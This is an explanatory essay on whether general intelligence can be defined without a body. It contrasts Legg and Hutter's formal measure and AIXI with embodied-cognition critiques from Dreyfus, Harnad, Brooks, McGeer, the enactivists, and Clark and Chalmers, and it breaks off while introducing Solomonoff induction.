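# Can intelligence be defined without a body? Dualist, physicalist and embodied definitions of general intelligence

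## What it means to define intelligence with or without a body

Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind disagree about whether a definition of intelligence has to mention a body. The best-known mathematical definitions leave it out, describing a system by its inputs and outputs and scoring it by how well it does across many kinds of problem. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a single measure for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they didn't tie it to particular senses or hardware. Critics, many of them from embodied cognition (a research tradition that treats the body as a working part of thinking), reply that this kind of measure describes a mind cut off from the world it is supposed to cope with. Predictions about how intelligent a machine could become depend partly on who is right.

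Suppose two machines sort parcels in identical warehouses. Each receives pictures from a camera and a point for every parcel that lands in the right bin, and each sends commands to a robot arm. After a year, both have received the same pictures and points and sent the same commands, all in the same order. The first machine's program runs on a server in another country, while the second's runs on a chip bolted to the arm, where a falling crate could crush it. The two sides disagree about whether the machines are equally intelligent.

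If the record is all that counts, they are. But a careless command could cost the first machine an arm and the second machine everything. The essay *The Problem with AIXI* presses this point against AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which no real computer could run. Any working approximation of AIXI would be a physical object, and its surroundings could affect it in unseen and sometimes drastic ways. (The server isn't exempt. It has a roof and a power supply, and it sits in the same universe as the crates, only further away.)

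### The record

Stating the disagreement exactly requires five terms, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The *agent* is whatever chooses actions. The *environment* is whatever receives those actions and returns observations and rewards. Much of the dispute is about where the agent ends and the environment begins. A *percept* is the observation and reward the agent receives at one step. The *history* is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the odds of each action, for every possible history.

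Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a coin game. In each round two 50-cent coins go up in the air, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show: 0, 1 or 2. A right guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar. A wrong guess wins nothing. Five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Action (guess) | Observation (heads) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
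| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With each percept in brackets, the history is 1 (2, 0) 1 (1, 1) 1 (2, 0) 2 (2, 1) 2 (1, 0). These guesses fit the policy "guess 1 for three rounds, then guess whichever number has come up most often", which is sensible if the coins might be biased. (With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds, while guessing 0 or 2 wins a quarter.) But "guess 1 three times, then 2 forever" gives the same five guesses, and the two policies would differ only later, if 1 overtook 2 as the most common number of heads. So one history isn't enough to identify the policy that produced it.

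This matters because Legg and Hutter score policies rather than single histories. A policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of action $a$ after history $h$, and the environment $\mu(o, r \mid h, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next percept. A year of matching histories therefore doesn't guarantee that the warehouse machines have equal scores. If they run the same program and would respond alike to any history, their scores are equal by construction.

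The notation does not specify what is doing the guessing. It could be an algorithm or, as Legg and Hutter put it, "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". They write that their framework "says nothing about how the agent or the environment actually work". A history of this kind is a *disembodied history*, meaning that it leaves out the sensors, limbs, memory and computer that produced it.

The crate example shows why that omission matters. A policy gives an action for every history, including those in which a crate has just crushed the chip, but the machine in the warehouse can't act at that point. A defender of the formal approach can attribute the loss to the environment, which ignores all commands and gives no reward once the crate falls. This keeps the mathematics intact, but it also means that the two warehouses were never the same environment, and that the machines face different problems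 without differing in intelligence. The dispute is mostly about whether this is a good answer or an evasion.

The formal theories add up a policy's rewards over a vast range of environments and give simple environments more weight, so they need a measure of simplicity. They define it using a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes such a machine print it, $K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$, where $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ its length and $U$ the machine. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list will print them. Environments also have a complexity, since programs can describe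 them. Complexity depends on the choice of $U$, the *reference machine*, but switching to another adds at most the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one, and that length is the same for every $x$. No program can compute $K$ in general, but programs can approximate it.

### Five meanings of "having a body"

The word "embodiment" has no settled meaning. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complained that nobody seemed able to define it in a way that excluded trivial cases. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, sorted the literature into six overlapping notions. Five meanings matter here, and whether intelligence can be defined without a body depends on which one is used.

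In the weakest sense, having a body means only that something physical does the thinking. The roboticist Oliver Brock argues in *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) that every intelligence has a body in this sense, since a thought is a change in a brain and a computation is a change in a circuit. In practice, he writes, "nothing can be disembodied". Both warehouse machines therefore have bodies, but so do chairs and tables, as Ziemke points out. Every intelligence has a body of this kind, but that settles little about how to define intelligence. Every known intelligence also has weight, and nobody wants to include weight in the definition. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, give the standard reply to the claim that computers are embodied. They argue that the hardware carries out the computation but is not a property of it, because the same program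 gives the same result on another computer. That is true as long as both computers keep running, which the crate puts in doubt.

A more demanding meaning requires sensors and actuators, the parts through which a system perceives the world and acts on it. Ziemke declined to make this a separate notion because it is hard to say how a sensor differs from any other channel through which the world can disturb a thing. One definition from 1999 required only that a system and its surroundings be able to disturb each other. Its own example was a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, since the outcrop and the wind disturb each other. Formal definitions partly adopt the requirement for sensors and actuators. Legg and Hutter's agent must have an input and an output, but their definition doesn't specify what these are made of, so the input could come from a typed message or a retina.

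A simulated body has limbs and a position inside a program. The philosopher Peter Wolfendale separates three jobs that a human body does. It physically realises the thinking, links the thinker causally to an environment, and gives the thinker a practical grip on that environment. One object need not do all three. Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, imagines isolated brains animating androids from a distance, and sees no barrier in principle to a virtual avatar serving its owner as a flesh body does. The first warehouse machine already divides the jobs between a program in one country and an arm in another. Whether a simulated body counts as a body is partly a choice of words. Ma and Narayanan speak of "virtual embodiment", yet they define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, which seems to rule it out.

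Some researchers mean a body of a particular, animal-like shape. Ziemke's simplest example is a wheeled robot from 1998 with two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears. The spacing helped the robot respond to certain sound frequencies, so it needed less internal processing, though it otherwise looked nothing like a cricket. A bolder version of the idea is that understanding meaning also depends on the body's shape. If people understand "grasping an idea" through the experience of grasping things, a robot with no gripper could hardly understand the phrase.

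This is a good reason to include hands in a definition of *human-like* intelligence, but a much weaker reason to include them in a definition of intelligence in general because, as Wolfendale explains, a feature that enables human thought need not constrain every possible mind. The example is a theorem by Stephen Smale, which implies that a sphere can turn inside out without creasing if its surface may pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and at first nobody could picture it. Several mathematicians, including Bernard Morin, who was blind, eventually found a way by working together. They had different senses to draw on, but they were thinking about the same sphere.

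The strictest meaning of "body" is a living body, one that can die. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held, roughly, that cognition is what living systems do in dealing with their surroundings, and that a living system continually produces and maintains itself. Cars and robots don't, since other processes make their parts. By this standard neither warehouse machine has a body, because even a chip that a crate can crush cannot heal itself. A definition of intelligence that required life would exclude every current AI system, however well it performed. Ziemke, who is sympathetic to the idea, admits that if all life is cognition, the theory fails to address what makes the cognition of humans and other higher animals special.

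### Defining, building and measuring

People also tend to conflate three claims when they argue about whether intelligence needs a body: that a definition of intelligence need not mention a body, that engineers could build something intelligent that has no body, and that a test could measure intelligence without taking the body into account. Each can be true while the others are false.

Ma and Narayanan break intelligence into motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and they argue that none of these requires a body. Their definition therefore leaves the body out. Yet they concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise *first* from embodied systems, because a rich and consistent simulated world is so hard to make. Someone could just as coherently hold the reverse, insisting that a definition name the physical system while expecting to build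 that system out of server racks.

Legg and Hutter say they offer a definition of intelligence, not a test for it. Their measure is a policy's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. They defend this with a comparison to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes some fixed list of tests, a person could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to define the ideal cleanly and accept imperfect tests.

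A tester who accepts a bodiless definition of intelligence still has to take the body into account. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who tests them by sight may conclude that they are unintelligent. Poor eyesight can likewise lower a person's score on a written exam. A low score may therefore reflect the senses a test relies on rather than intelligence, and the tester has to consider the subject's body to tell which.

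### Two kinds of dualism

Critics often call the bodiless definitions "dualist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) defines dualism about the mind as the theory that the mental and the physical are fundamentally different kinds of thing. *Substance dualism*, the version people associate with Descartes, treats the mind as a thing in its own right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind* describes this mind as a thinking thing that lacks size, shape, solidity and location.

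*Physicalism* is the opposing view that everything is physical, or at least depends wholly on what is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains this dependence with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Two pictures made of dots can't differ in how symmetrical or cluttered they are unless they differ somewhere in their dots. In the same way, physicalists say, two minds can't differ without a physical difference somewhere. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that physicalism became dominant around the 1960s and has stayed so. One major reason is the argument that everything that has a cause has a physical cause, including human behaviour.

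*Functionalism* defines a mental state by what it does. To take a simplified example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. A Martian made of silicon could be in that state, and so, logically, could a ghost, if ghosts had states with the right causes and effects. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) calls the doctrine "officially neutral between materialism and dualism" (materialism is another name for physicalism). Legg and Hutter call their own approach "unabashedly functional", but they consider only a system's inputs and outputs, while functionalism also considers how its inner states relate to one another. They would therefore rate an enormous table of ready-made answers as highly as any other system that performed as well.

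None of this commits them to Descartes's dualism, which is a claim about what exists. Separating an agent from its environment is a choice about how to describe a system. Engineers have long done the same in control theory, where they separate a controller from the plant it controls. An engineer can draw a thermostat and the room in separate boxes and still believe that the thermostat has a physical location.

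The line can still mislead a theorist who forgets having drawn it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself as part of it. Emmy is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" because they are outside the environment they act on. The term doesn't imply a soul, and Alexei has an ordinary brain. They object that many theories of rational action model every agent on Alexei, when real agents are in Emmy's position. Other critics find the same split inside the machine, and call it *computational dualism* when people treat software as a mind and hardware as its body.

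There are three kinds of definition. In a *dualist definition*, the agent computes outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it, so the two warehouse machines are equally intelligent. In a *physicalist definition*, the agent is inside the environment, which computes the agent and can change it, so the calculation has to include the crate. An *embodied definition* counts the body, or the particular physical system, as part of what is intelligent, and a program has no score until someone specifies what it runs on.

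## Early thinking machines and the case for the body, 1948 to 1998

Alan Turing considered giving a thinking machine a body in 1948, when only a handful of computers existed. His report *Intelligent Machinery*, written for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes replacing every part of a man with machinery, using cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which would put the public in some danger, and it would still know nothing of food, sex or sport. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impracticable. He proposed to start with a brain that had at most sight, speech and hearing, and to try it on games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Programs without bodies have since become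 good at all five, including language learning, which Turing worried depended too much on senses and movement.

That was a decision about what to build, but Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* also left the body out of its test for intelligence. The interrogator can't see, touch or hear the competitors, and Turing saw little point in dressing a machine in "artificial flesh". Neither text defines intelligence in a way that leaves out the body, and the 1950 paper ends by suggesting that people also try giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it like a child.

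### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, claimed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

In their terms, a symbol is a physical pattern that can form part of a larger structure, called an expression. A physical symbol system holds a changing collection of expressions and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression *designates* an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. If an expression designates one of the system's own processes, the system can *interpret* the expression by carrying out that process. An ordinary general-purpose computer very nearly meets the definition.

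"Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system so that it showed general intelligence. "General intelligent action" has the same scope as human action, meaning that in any real situation the system can behave in ways that suit its own ends and the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, another short, general law that evidence could overturn.

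The hypothesis requires very little in the way of a body. "Physical" means only that the system obeys the laws of physics and that engineers could build it. Critics could challenge the claim that a symbol system is necessary for intelligence by finding a creature that acted intelligently without symbols, or the claim that it is sufficient by showing that a symbol system could never cope with the world, however large it grew.

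### Relevance, skill and meaning

AI researchers had relied on the assumption of sufficiency for years before Newell and Simon named it, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was already attacking it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). One of his arguments was that a program that reasons from stored facts has to pick out the few that are relevant to the situation. If it picks them by a rule, it needs another rule to recognise that the first one applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they are always already in a situation, with a body, needs and habits that make some things stand out.

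His example is a bet on a horse race. A program could weigh the horse's age, past results and jockey, and might do fairly well. But the result could also depend on the horse's goldenrod allergy, or on a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. Nobody could list every such fact beforehand, yet a person who hears of the quarrel sees at once that it might matter.

Dreyfus's argument about skill starts from the fact that people can do things without being able to say how, such as staying upright on a bicycle. If much of intelligence is know-how of this kind, and a program contains only explicit instructions, then the program lacks much of intelligence.

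Both arguments assume that somebody has to write the rules down. They are much weaker against a neural network, which learns from examples and so doesn't need a programmer to list what is relevant. Dreyfus recognised this, and in the book's 1992 edition he argued instead that a network would probably have to have humanlike needs and a humanlike body to generalise as people do. That may be true, but it only concerns humanlike generalisation, and resembling people does not in itself raise a system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

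The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had a different complaint, which he called the *symbol grounding problem* in a 1990 paper. *Grounding* is the link between symbols and the things outside them that gives the symbols meaning. Imagine trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more entries, and none of them ever leads to a horse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

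1. A symbol system handles its symbols by their shapes, according to rules.
2. If every symbol gets its meaning only from other symbols, the chain of definitions never reaches anything else.
3. People can supply the meaning when they read the output, but then the meaning is in their heads. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains, the symbols in a book mean nothing to the book.
4. So if symbols are to mean something to the system itself, some of them must connect to the world in another way.

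Harnad was building on John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules and convinces everyone outside that they understand the language. But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's argument also targeted neural networks, while Harnad criticized only symbolic AI and thought the problem was solvable. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution, which starts with the senses. The system forms a sensory likeness of an object and reduces it to the features that distinguish the object's category. A name for the category then has a meaning that doesn't depend on other names, and the system can combine such names to define others. In Harnad's example, a system that has grounded "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a description.

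If Harnad is right, intelligence, or at least understanding, needs senses, but it doesn't necessarily need limbs, flesh or a particular shape. Newell and Simon's definition of designation already required a link between a symbol and its object, so a symbol system with a camera and an arm would meet much of Harnad's requirement. Legg and Hutter's agent also has an input for observations, but their definition measures performance, while Harnad's problem is about meaning. To use Harnad against them, a critic must also argue either that a system without grounded symbols would perform badly or that nothing counts as intelligent unless it understands.

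Even a body may not be enough to give symbols meaning. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) separates physical reference, Harnad's main concern, from the harder problem of how a symbol comes to be *about* something, and concludes that none of the proposed solutions had really explained the latter. The textbook *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still uses the symbol grounding problem and applies it to text, on the grounds that words are also symbols.

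### Robots without plans

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, challenged the other half of the hypothesis. He criticized robots like Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey repeated a cycle in which a camera captured images of the room, a computer turned them into a symbolic model, a program called STRIPS used the model to make a plan, and the robot carried out the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, by Lawrence Shapiro and Shannon Spaulding, notes that some tasks took days, in surroundings that the researchers had carefully arranged to be easy for the robot to see.

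Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) argues that robots were held back by the internal model of the world placed between sensing and acting. Brooks argued that evolution took far longer to produce creatures that could move about and sense their surroundings than to get from those creatures to reasoning, which suggests that moving and sensing are the hard part. A robot in constant touch with its surroundings can look at them again whenever it needs to, so it has little use for an internal copy and can, in his phrase, "use the world as its own model". He concluded that engineers should build simple but complete robots, get them working in ordinary rooms and add abilities one at a time.

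His robot Allen had three layers of control:

1. *Avoid* used the readings from 12 sonar sensors. If something was in the way, the robot stopped, turned and went on. This layer worked alone, so the robot would also move away from a person who walked up to it.
2. *Wander* chose a random heading every ten seconds or so. Avoid kept running underneath, and it altered the heading whenever an obstacle came near.
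3. *Explore* chose a distant place and steered towards it. It suppressed Wander, since random headings would have taken the robot off course, and it corrected for the detours that Avoid caused.

Each layer consisted of simple machines that passed messages to one another. A higher layer could override, or *subsume*, a lower one, so Brooks called the design the subsumption architecture. If a higher layer failed, the lower ones kept working. Allen had no map of the room and no central planner, yet it seemed to people watching to have goals.

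It is less clear what this proved about intelligence. Brooks didn't rule out every kind of representation. In a later clarification, quoted by Jordanous (2020) in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he rejected traditional schemes and explicit goals but allowed "partial models of the world". Another of his robots, Herbert, which was meant to find and collect drink cans, was very unreliable, and by 1998 there was still no record of it completing the whole task without a mistake.

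Some tasks also seem to need an internal model, whichever robot performs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Mohan Matthen's example of an animal that has learned to get from A to B and from A to C, and then works out how to get from B to C. It has never made that trip, so it must be using some record of how the three places are related. A person deciding whether a half-sawn tree would fall on the house is in a similar position, because the tree hasn't fallen yet. General intelligence surely includes this kind of reasoning. Allen is good evidence that insect-like behaviour doesn't need a plan, but Newell and Simon's claim was about behaviour with the same scope as a human's.

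Allen's sonar readings travelled down a cable to a separate computer, which ran the control program. Allen was therefore like the warehouse machine whose program runs in another country, although the distance was much shorter. Brooks's case for continuous sensing and acting didn't depend on where the computing happened.

Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that continuous sensing and acting don't require a robot. An operating system or a database is a real environment that people use and change for their own purposes, and a program can sense and act on it by issuing commands. Etzioni therefore considered robotics neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and experiments in software were also cheaper.

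### A machine that walks downhill

The clearest demonstration of what a body can contribute came from an unintelligent machine. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) described a two-legged machine that walked down a gentle slope using only gravity and inertia. Most walking robots of the 1980s used motors and control programs to move their legs through each step. A wooden toy that waddles downhill by itself inspired McGeer's design.

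Tad McGeer explained the physics by taking the rim off a wagon wheel. What remains is a hub with spokes, which "walks" by tipping from one spoke to the next. Each landing costs some speed. If $\Omega$ is the wheel's rate of rotation, the rates just before and just after a landing are related by

$$\Omega_{\text{after}} = \eta\,\Omega_{\text{before}}, \qquad \eta = 1 - \frac{1 - \cos 2\alpha}{1 + r^2},$$

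where $2\alpha$ is the angle between neighbouring spokes and $r$, measured in spoke lengths, increases as more of the mass lies far from the hub. In one of McGeer's examples $\eta$ is 0.90. On level ground such a wheel loses a tenth of its speed at every step and grinds to a halt. On a slope, gravity adds the same amount of energy each step, while the energy lost in landing increases with speed. A wheel that is going too fast therefore slows down, and one that is going a little too slowly speeds up. A small error in speed shrinks by a factor of about $\eta^2$, or 0.81, with every step. Nothing measures the speed, but the wheel returns to the right one anyway.

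McGeer turned this wheel into a walker by keeping only two spokes, joining them at a hip and giving them curved feet. While one leg rolls over its foot, the other swings forward as a pendulum. In the idealised version, a step takes about 65% of the pendulum's full period, so gravity and the distribution of mass along the leg set the timing of the gait. A robot with powered legs would need a program to calculate that timing.

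The real machine had a centre leg that alternated with a pair of outer legs, like a person on crutches, which stopped it from falling sideways. McGeer's 1988 report of the same title gives each leg's mass as 1.94 kilograms and length as 53 centimetres. More than 40% of the machine was lead, added to get the balance right. At that stage its best run was four steps, but by 1990 it was walking the length of three six-foot tables. Someone started it by hand, and after a few steps it settled into a steady gait at 0.46 metres per second on a 2.5% slope, with a stride angle typical of human walking. The calculations showed that small disturbances in speed, leg swing and step length would die away.

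The machine wasn't entirely passive. Its legs were stiff, so the swinging foot would have hit the ground without help. Switches in the soles triggered small motors that lifted the opposite foot and lowered it again in time for the next step, so the foot lifting was controlled even though the gait was not. Those motors used about 3 joules a step, while the walking itself used about 0.2. A little friction in the hip was enough to ruin the walk, and shifting a leg's centre of mass by a few millimetres noticeably changed it. The machine couldn't turn, climb or stop itself.

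Roboticists later adopted the name *morphological computation* for cases where a body's shape and material do work that a program would otherwise have to do. A swinging leg may not compute anything, but it reduces the computation needed to control the robot. In *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* (2004), Russ Tedrake and colleagues added a few motors to a passive walker and let the machine's dynamics "solve a large portion of the control problem". Simple controllers could then move it across flat ground and up a small slope.

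This raises a difficulty for any definition that scores policies. A robot with badly designed legs could use a sophisticated program to force them through the same motions as McGeer's walker. If the agent is whatever sends commands to the motors, the walker's agent does almost nothing except lift feet, because its good legs belong to the environment, while the other robot's agent does something difficult. If the agent is the whole machine, the two do the same thing. The mathematics works either way and provides no rule for choosing the boundary between agent and environment.

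### Enactivism

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch founded *enactivism* with *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Enactivism is the view that cognition consists in an organism's activity in its world and is not confined to the brain. They reasoned that what an animal perceives depends on how it moves, and that how it moves depends on its body and on what it has perceived before. They concluded that an animal and the world it deals with take shape together, so its mind does not copy a world that is already complete. Colour was one of their main examples. Species with different receptors sort the same light into different colours, so there is no single set of colours for all of them to discover.

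They also cited an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and let them see only under controlled conditions. Some kittens walked around, each pulling another kitten in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. When the experimenters released them after some weeks, the walkers behaved normally, while the passengers bumped into objects and fell over edges.

A formal definition of intelligence can account for the kitten experiment, though some take the result as evidence against bodiless accounts of the mind. A history includes actions as well as observations, and the two kittens' histories differ in their actions because only one kitten was walking. But a formal definition can't accommodate the stronger claim that there is no environment to describe until a creature with a particular body is living in it. Legg and Hutter specify an environment first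 and then let any policy act in it. This approach is defensible because a physicist can describe the light falling on a pigeon without seeing the colours the pigeon sees, and can use that description to predict which lights it will tell apart.

Enactivism later split, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three strands. One treats mental processes as an enriched form of the processes by which living things maintain themselves (some of its heirs hold that cognition needs a body that can die). Another explains perception by how sensations change with movement. A third, radical strand tries to explain the mind without mental representation altogether.

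### Three theses about the body

The critics of symbolic AI defended several different claims. Shapiro (2007), in *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme*, sorted the field into three lines of research, and his encyclopedia article with Spaulding organises it around three theses, *conceptualization*, *replacement* and *constitution*. A person can accept any one of these theses without the others, and they have very different consequences for a bodiless definition of intelligence.

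Conceptualization is the thesis that a creature's body limits and shapes the concepts it can have. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract matters through metaphors, as when they think of an election as a race, and that these metaphors rest on basic concepts such as *up* and *front*, which come from moving an upright body around. They suggested that a spherical creature would lack some of these concepts. No such creature is available to test, but psychologists have looked for traces of the body in human concepts. Even if the thesis is true, it does little to undermine a definition of intelligence that doesn't require a body, because a measure meant to cover flies and chatbots already has to compare minds with different concepts. The thesis would matter only if doing well in general required some concept that comes with a particular body.

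Replacement is the claim that explanations of the mind should drop symbols, representation and inference in favour of bodily interaction. Its inspirations include Brooks's robots and the centrifugal governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. When the engine speeds up, a spindle turns faster and two metal balls swing outwards and rise, which closes the steam valve and slows the engine. The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed the governor as a better model of cognition than the computer because it regulates speed without calculating how far off the speed is.

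If replacement is right, Newell and Simon were wrong to call symbols necessary. But Legg and Hutter specify nothing about an agent's insides, so Brooks's robot Allen has a policy just as Shakey does. Their definition therefore accommodates Brooks's robots better than the symbolic theory he was attacking. The governor is slightly harder to fit into their definition, because its balls and valve affect each other continuously, whereas a history proceeds in turns. Very short turns would approximate this continuous interaction closely.

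The serious threat to defining intelligence without a body is constitution, the claim that the body, and perhaps some of the world, is part of the thinking system and not just a cause of what happens in it. Shapiro and Spaulding explain the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is in the scone. If bodies are like baking powder, a definition that scores a program leaves out part of the thinker.

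The usual argument for constitution is that brain, body and world influence one another so continuously that they form a single system. For example, someone writing an essay scribbles a note, reads it, has a new thought because of it and scribbles again. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that influencing a process doesn't make something part of it. The surface of a bowling lane affects the ball's spin, but the lane isn't spinning. Shapiro and Spaulding answer that a part needn't do what the whole does. A neuron is part of a brain even if no thinking takes place inside it, so the paper could be part of the writing system even though it doesn't write. This answers the objection but doesn't establish the thesis, which still requires showing that the paper is more than a useful tool.

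The constitution claim also does not by itself rule out a bodiless definition. Someone who accepts it can count the body as part of the agent and then score the policy of the whole. To block this, a critic must also claim that the particular body matters beyond what it does.

### The functionalist reply and the extended mind

Functionalists deny that addition. They treat the body as they treat pain, as something that matters for its causal role and could be replaced by anything else with that role. So no particular body is essential, even if every thinker needs something to fill the role.

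McGeer's walker shows both the strength and the limit of this reply. A motor and a program could replace the pendulum by swinging the leg just as gravity does, but they would have to move a real leg. A perfect computer simulation of the leg would not move the walker down the slope. Whether a simulated body could fill the body's role in *thinking* depends on what that role is, which is partly a matter for experiment. A critic could still argue that the role is too intricate for anything but flesh to fill, but that is a prediction about engineering and doesn't belong in a definition of intelligence.

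In *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) ask where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins, and use functionalist reasoning to argue that the mind can extend into the environment. They defend *active externalism*, the view that the environment plays an active part in driving thought. Their best-known case involves two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too.

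The argument rests on the *parity principle*: if something in the world does a job that people would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. By stipulation, Otto's notebook does for him what biological memory does for Inga. So if Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers stressed that Otto always has the notebook to hand and trusts its contents without checking, so the principle doesn't cover every book he might consult.

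Adams and Aizawa reply that the notebook's marks have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. This is close to Harnad's point about books. Clark answers that not everything in a brain has such meaning either, and that Otto's brain supplies plenty of it when he reads. Robert Rupert thinks it simpler to say that minds use tools, and that the notebook needn't be part of Otto any more than an axe is part of a woodcutter. His account explains the same behaviour with less change to our usual view of the mind, so the case that the notebook is literally part of Otto's mind is far from conclusive.

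Even so, Shapiro has argued that the parity argument creates a problem for embodied cognition. The argument works only if it doesn't matter what a memory is made of, so a mind that can include a notebook could presumably also include a server. Anyone who uses the argument to extend the mind beyond the skull has therefore accepted that bodies, *as bodies*, don't matter, which is what proponents of embodied cognition set out to deny.

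Otto's case still leaves the difficulty of deciding where an agent ends and its environment begins. He and Inga can follow the same policy if the notebook is part of him, but if it is part of his environment, Otto himself has a poor memory and uses a book to compensate. Either way, a stranger could change the address in the notebook to 54th Street, and Otto would go there.

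## Intelligence defined by a record of actions and observations, 2000 to 2007

A mathematical theory of agents has to specify the boundary between agent and environment, which Otto's notebook blurs. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter drew it around the decision-making alone. His agent, AIXI, sends out actions, receives percepts and has no other contact with its environment. In 2007, Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the same mathematics to give every policy a score. To justify calling the score "intelligence", they started from other people's definitions.

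### From 71 definitions to one sentence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter themselves. Three features recur in them: intelligence belongs to an individual agent dealing with an environment, it has to do with succeeding at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

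Legg and Hutter left reasoning, planning and learning out of their definition because they thought an agent without these abilities would fail in many environments. They treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, whichever ones an agent has.

The sentence also leaves out parts of some definitions. One psychologist's definition began with "Sensory capacity", and another called intelligence "A biological mechanism". Several AI researchers mentioned limited time or computing power, as Newell and Simon did. These are minority views, so the sentence is a fair summary of what the definitions share. It is weaker evidence that the body doesn't matter, because psychologists were mostly defining intelligence in people, who all have bodies, and so had little reason to mention it.

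### From the sentence to a formula

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter needed a quantity for each part. They represented goals as rewards because they didn't want to assume that every machine understands language. A trainer can't explain to a cat what it should do, for example, but can reward it for doing the right thing.

Legg and Hutter took "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Because of this cap, they didn't have to decide how much future rewards should count. For example, if each step of delay cut a reward's value by 5%, a reward of 0.7 would be worth about 0.42 ten steps ahead and only 0.004 a hundred steps ahead. An agent would then have little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, which may be enough for some games but not others.

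That still leaves infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter took their weights from *Solomonoff induction*, a theory of prediction that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

### Solomonoff induction

Someone taking an intelligence test might be asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when $k$ is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 next. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. This preference is known as Occam's razor, and Solomonoff expressed it mathematically.

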